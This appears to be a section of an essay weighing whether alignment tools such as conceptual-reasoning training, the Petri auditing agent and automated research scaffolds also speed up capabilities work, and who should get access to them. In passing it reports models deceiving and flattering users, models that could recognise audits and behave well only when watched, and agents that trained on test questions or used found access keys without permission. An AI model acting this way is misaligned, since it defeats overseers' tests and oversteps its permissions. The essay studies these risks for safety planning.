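Some research also has to happen in sequence. In one simplified model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. Hiring more people doesn't shorten these longer pieces. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could finish each one in six months, which is one reason to hand the work off to AI, if people can trust it.

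The critic thinks trust will be a harder requirement to meet than conceptual skill, which may come with more capable models anyway. Models already flatter users, deceive them and depart from the character their developers intended, and more intensive training may add worse problems. The critic therefore prefers direct work on alignment, such as making models less aware that they are being tested, which should help capabilities research less. The critic argues that improving conceptual reasoning takes an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, but doesn't claim to know that it does more harm than good.

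### Can one kind of reasoning improve alone?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can improve a model's philosophical reasoning without also improving its other reasoning. The critic doubts it and cites step-by-step prompting as a warning. Asking a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. Companies then trained models to write out their reasoning without being asked, which led to a major advance in capabilities.

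Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning probably accounts for only part of this gap, because companies put most of their effort into the reasoning models.

This history shows that an elicitation technique can grow into something much larger than its inventors expected. It is weaker evidence about narrow skills, because step-by-step prompting worked on any problem with several steps, including mathematics. A prompt that helped a model find the weak premise in a philosophical argument might have fewer uses.

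The critic also cites training on logic problems, which improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests. But logic and mathematics are similar, since both have definite answers and reward long chains of deduction. The result doesn't show how much practice at judging philosophical arguments would help a model design a training run.

Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index rose steadily for almost two years before the index came out, while companies were training models heavily on problems that a computer can check. This is some indirect evidence that training on checkable problems also improves conceptual reasoning, although the models changed in many other ways too. It supports the critic's view that conceptual reasoning will improve anyway, but it doesn't show that improving conceptual reasoning makes models better at programming or AI research.

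Models have also improved at different rates on the three tests. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, while even the best models remained well below the ceiling at judging arguments. Fable 5 also scored lower than Opus 5 on the overall index, although it is Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks. So even closely related kinds of reasoning can improve somewhat separately. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, gains on one prompt-injection benchmark barely carried over to another. But those were small models learning to pass a particular test, and such a narrow gain would be useless for alignment research.

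Supporters need training on a dataset of arguments to generalise to new alignment questions, but not much further. Greenblatt and Stastny rely on a good deal of generalisation, since they hope practice at forecasting will improve judgement on questions nobody can score. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

Researchers could test this directly by training a model on rated arguments and measuring its gains on new philosophical arguments, alignment questions and AI research tasks. If the model improved only on the first two, that would be the kind of example the critic says would count against the objection. A large gain on the research tasks would confirm the critic's fear.

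### Have companies already taken the easy gains?

The critic also accuses some supporters of inconsistency. These supporters say outsiders can make real progress on conceptual reasoning because AI companies ignore it. But when someone raises the risk of speeding up capabilities, they answer that companies have spent billions of dollars and already found all the easy improvements. The critic thinks it is hard to hold both views while admitting that conceptual reasoning helps capabilities research.

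The best reply is that companies neglect skills they can't score. A company quickly learns whether its model writes working code, and loses customers if the code fails. Greenblatt and Stastny see no comparable pressure to make a model wise about questions with poor feedback. Companies may find it simpler to train on tasks that are easy to check and hope other skills improve too. If so, easy gains could remain in philosophy even if none are left in programming.

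This makes two of the three claims compatible, but improving a neglected skill that also helps capabilities research could speed up that research by an unusually large amount. Supporters therefore have to argue that conceptual reasoning matters much more to alignment research than to capabilities research.

To see how much more, suppose a better model doubles the speed of conceptual work, which takes up 30% of alignment research and 5% of capabilities research. (These shares are invented.) By Amdahl's law, the speed-ups are

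alignment: 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 1.18, or about 18%

capabilities: 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/2) = 1.03, or about 3%.

Alignment gains about seven times as much as capabilities research. But in the example from "The argument for building early", where 500 people used a tool and 5,000 lost time if dangerous AI came sooner, alignment had to gain more than ten times as much. The project would fail that test unless conceptual work took up less than about 3.5% of capabilities research. It would pass easily if half of the 5,000 could use the better model, which is more plausible for a model with good judgement than for a tool that only alignment researchers need. However, shares of working time may understate the help to capabilities, because an hour spent choosing the right experiment can save months of computing.

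The reply about neglect may not hold for long either. A benchmark lets companies score a skill they couldn't score before, and Anthropic researchers helped build this one. Based on progress so far, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year. If so, an outside project might bring the skill forward by only some months, which would limit both the benefit and the harm.

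### Skill and trust in a handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny agree with the critic that a handoff needs trustworthy models. For most of their post, they assume that someone else has dealt with scheming. But they estimate that if companies carry on as they are, somewhat more of the risk comes from models that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming models. For a careful company with months to spare, they estimate that most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. The critic's point is therefore strongest for careful companies, which are also the most likely to follow a plan like Greenblatt and Stastny's.

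Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being skilled enough for a handoff and a 30% chance of being trustworthy enough. If these are independent, the handoff succeeds with probability

0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.

Raising the chance of sufficient skill by 10 points gives 27%, while raising the chance of sufficient trustworthiness by as much gives 32%. The critic is therefore right that work on trustworthiness is worth more if sufficient trustworthiness is less likely than sufficient skill.

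However, a model's skill and trustworthiness may not be independent. Greenblatt and Stastny argue for improving judgement mainly because it would let a company hand off to a weaker model, which is less likely to scheme. If the weaker model had the same 80% chance of being skilled enough and a 45% chance of being trustworthy, the handoff would succeed 36% of the time. With these invented figures, improving judgement helps more than the direct work on trust.

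That gain depends on the company choosing the weaker model. If it keeps training until a fixed date regardless of what its models can do, it gets a model that is just as powerful and better at planning, which may also make it better at scheming. If it never hands off the research, the people checking the work will remain the bottleneck, and better conceptual reasoning will bring less benefit for the same risk.

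Better reasoning could also make a model less trustworthy. Some readers of these proposals worry about models whose goals differ from people's in ways the models haven't recognized. Such a model might behave well until it became good enough at philosophy to work out its own goals.

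## Who should have access to the tools

Limiting who may use a tool can reduce spillover into capabilities work, but it may also shut out alignment researchers who would have benefited. Builders have made very different choices about access.

### What builders have chosen

A member of the 2022 survey team proposed sharing its tools only with alignment researchers. He accepted that the tools could do more harm than good, especially if the team sold them or gave them to everybody. He also wanted to keep private any dataset that wasn't specific to alignment.

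In 2025 Coordinal Research made a similar plan to open its core infrastructure only to vetted alignment researchers but publish what the system produced, including papers, benchmarks and generated code. It also planned to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and hoped to work on them with government bodies and testing organisations. Coordinal closed in spring 2026, so the plan never had a long trial.

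Anthropic has released its tools to anyone who wants them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) announced the auditing tool and explained that the company wants more people to audit models, because models can misbehave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and kept the tool open. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) released an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy. The code, sandbox and datasets for the April experiment followed. Anthropic published the August scaffold so that others could build on it and align their own models.

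SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a directory entry for the April code, lists the code under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and doesn't require users to publish their changes. A company could therefore adapt the code for capabilities research without telling anyone.

With the third version of Petri, Anthropic handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes tools for testing AI, so that people would see the results as neutral. Anyone can still use Petri.

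Sequent, a non-profit announced in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, will publish openly and quickly by default, after reviewing its work for dual-use risks. It also hopes to share its automation software with related organisations. However, AI companies may require strict security before they give outsiders access to their newest models, and Sequent doesn't yet know how much sharing those requirements would allow.

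### What people gain from open tools

Petri shows why outside checking matters. In Anthropic's first published comparison, which covered 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with GPT-5 for the safest behaviour. A sceptic can rerun the comparison with different scenarios or a different judge. The choice of judge affects the results, as GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic tried to reduce such bias by using five models as both auditors and judges, in all 25 combinations.

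Open tools are also useful outside the large companies. The UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic hopes other researchers will improve the tests, since no single organisation can audit models comprehensively.

Sharing also saves people from building the same thing twice. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon writing a test of how much models rely on their written reasoning. With Petri, they recreated it in about 15 minutes.

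Outsiders can check a published training method without the agent that invented it, so they need a research agent's code less than they need the code for a test. Coordinal's plan to publish only results would have allowed a good deal of checking, but readers would also have needed the logs to learn how many attempts failed and whether the agent cheated.

Publishing a test can make it less useful, because future models may learn to recognise it. Petri's simulated users have a distinctive style. In one analysis, they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a sample of real chats. A model trained on published transcripts might recognise this style and behave well only during audits. Petri's third version has an add-on that makes audits more realistic by using the instructions and scaffold of a real product, but it can't stop models from learning about the test from their training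 data.

### When secrecy helps

Keeping a tool private slows capabilities researchers only until they have something equally good. Suppose a private agent would make their work 5% faster than the commercial agents they already use, and they will have an equivalent in two months. Secrecy then delays capabilities by

0.05 × 2 = 0.1 months,

or about three days. If a new method would make their work 30% faster and nobody else would discover it for a year, secrecy delays capabilities by

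0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months.

The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that all capabilities researchers would adopt the tool. Alignment researchers without access also lose its help during the delay, so even a long delay isn't necessarily worthwhile. But if everyone gets the tool, capabilities researchers may gain more from it than alignment researchers, because safety is harder to measure than capabilities, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also notes.

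A new method is also hard to keep secret. If Coordinal's system had written excellent papers, publishing them would have shown competitors that automated research worked. OpenAI revealed its text-insertion feature in much the same way. A team that wants to protect a new method may have to delay publishing its results as well as its code.

Vetting individual researchers doesn't solve the problem if they work for AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both used the 2022 dataset, also do capabilities research. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), AI companies had no detailed, publicly auditable plans for using automated researchers, and would have very strong incentives to use them on capabilities.

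The paper recommends that a government-backed or otherwise centralised project list the safety research it wants from alignment agents and decide how much authority to give them. It also recommends a hard limit on how much the agents may speed up development, since work that goes 30 times as fast could need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Without such rules, a company that keeps an alignment agent to itself still makes it available to its own capabilities teams.

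### Pointing a safety scaffold at capability scores

Anthropic's full report on the August experiment describes the scaffold in enough detail to separate the parts that concern safety from the rest.

| Part of the August scaffold | What a capabilities team would do with it |
|---|---|
| Briefing on the failure to fix | Rewrite it for a new goal |
| Scored and hidden benchmarks | Replace them |
| Literature survey | Have the agents search a different subject |
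| Check that general abilities haven't fallen | Drop it or change what it protects |
| Monitor's rules against cheating | Keep most of them |
| Training loop, forum, leaderboard and memory file | Keep them |

The changes look modest. Anthropic put a lot of work into validating the benchmarks, but capabilities researchers already have plenty of their own. In discussing what could go wrong, Chen and colleagues cover failures that no benchmark measures, alignment progress that falls behind because feedback is slow, and agents that cheat, but they don't mention reuse by capabilities researchers.

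No published study seems to have measured how well a safety scaffold raises capability scores. The closest evidence is from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which gave commercial agents the equivalent capabilities task. Each agent received a small model that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, one benchmark on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on a single processor. The agents had internet access but no starter code or data. A full run had 28 tasks, pairing each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and health advice.

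The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had trained scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format, since the untrained models reached 18.1% when their prompts included a few worked examples. But on narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the developers. One trained a Google model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

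Newer general agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for three of the four models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the average from 4.5% to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the developer's version, which scored 44.8%.

Capabilities researchers also have specialised scaffolds. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several. DataMaster gives agents a shared pool of data and a memory of what worked, much like the forum in Anthropic's experiment. AutoTrainess guides agents through planning, preparing data, training and evaluation.

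Anthropic's release therefore probably gave capabilities researchers little they didn't already have. The April experiment also supports this. Wen and colleagues gave their agents basic training functions, existing methods to build on, and ways to submit results and share work, but no detailed workflow that competitors could copy.

Protection against cheating may be the most useful part of the tools for a capabilities team. Some of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Others found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. Anthropic's code monitor and hidden tests make its agents' safety results more trustworthy, and would do the same for capabilities results.

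### Three tools compared

| | Alignment literature dataset | Auditing agent | General research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most? | Alignment researchers and people building tools for them | Safety teams and outside testers | Teams with clear scores and a lot of computing power, often capabilities teams |
| What is new? | The selection and cleaning of mostly public text | The scenarios and the criteria for judging them | Perhaps the way agents share work, or the checks on cheating |
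| What do competitors already have? | The same papers and posts | Their own tests, and Petri | Commercial agents and published scaffolds |
| Can the builder undo a release? | No, but there is little to take back | No, but it can write new scenarios | No, unless it runs the agent on its own servers |

The case for publishing the dataset is strong, because a capabilities team could collect the same text and most of it wouldn't help their work. Publishing records of how researchers choose experiments and abandon bad ideas requires more caution, because developers could use them to train an agent in research judgement, which is useful for more than alignment.

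An auditing agent can also help improve some capabilities. Petri's auditor simulates users and software, so someone could use it to create practice tasks for agents. But it may struggle to imitate complicated software or large calculations, which would make it a poor source of training for difficult technical work. A bigger concern is that models will learn to recognise the published scenarios. To reduce this risk, a builder can release the software but keep some scenarios private for later tests.

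Who should have access to a general research agent depends on whether it outperforms the agents people can already buy. A builder could test this by running the agent and a commercial one on PostTrainBench with the same underlying model. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $600–750 for the model and up to $840 for processors, so three runs of each agent would cost less than $10,000. The average score for Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. If both agents varied that much, a difference of less than about 4 points could be chance.

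If the new agent did no better, keeping the code private would protect very little. If it did much better, the builder could run it on its own servers for known users, record what they did with it and withdraw their access. The builder could still publish the code later, but couldn't take it back from people who had copied it. The test covers only small models and narrow goals, so a good result would justify caution but wouldn't measure the harm.

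AI companies can also restrict the models that power these agents, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. This gives companies some control over how people use an open scaffold, but users can switch to a model they run themselves. In the *TrainExplorer* results for Qwen3-4B, Claude Code scored 30.3% with Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, compared with 30.8% with Claude Opus 4.8.

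A published scaffold could help smaller teams working with open models more than the largest companies, which may learn little from it because they have their own. The critic who objected to speeding up conceptual reasoning also considers advances in open models dangerous.

### Agreeing on rules for dangerous findings

The same critic proposed in 2026 that people doing dual-use research invite a lot of outside criticism, in public unless the idea is too dangerous to discuss, and commit in advance to a policy for handling dangerous information. The critic worries that even vague details of a technique may be enough for someone to reproduce it.

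Writing the policy early makes it easier to follow. Once a team has an impressive result, it wants credit and perhaps more funding, and a competitor may be about to publish. Asking many people at that point whether to release the result also reveals it to them.

For example, before running the PostTrainBench comparison, a team could agree not to share the code if its method led by more than 5 points. Two named reviewers from outside the team would then see the result, and the team would publish nothing about the method for six months unless both reviewers agreed. The policy would also have to cover announcing that the method had succeeded.

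A policy like this has weaknesses. The team may choose friendly reviewers, and reviewers can leak information. The team may also find something dangerous that its benchmark doesn't measure. The organisation may close, as Coordinal did, so the policy should specify who keeps the private code and who may use it afterwards.

Sequent has committed to reviewing its work for dual-use risks before publishing it, but in its announcement it doesn't name the reviewers or explain what would make them withhold a result. Coordinal's safety cases might have provided some of that detail. Funders could require a written policy before they pay for the work, because a team has less reason to accept limits once it has a result it wants to publish.
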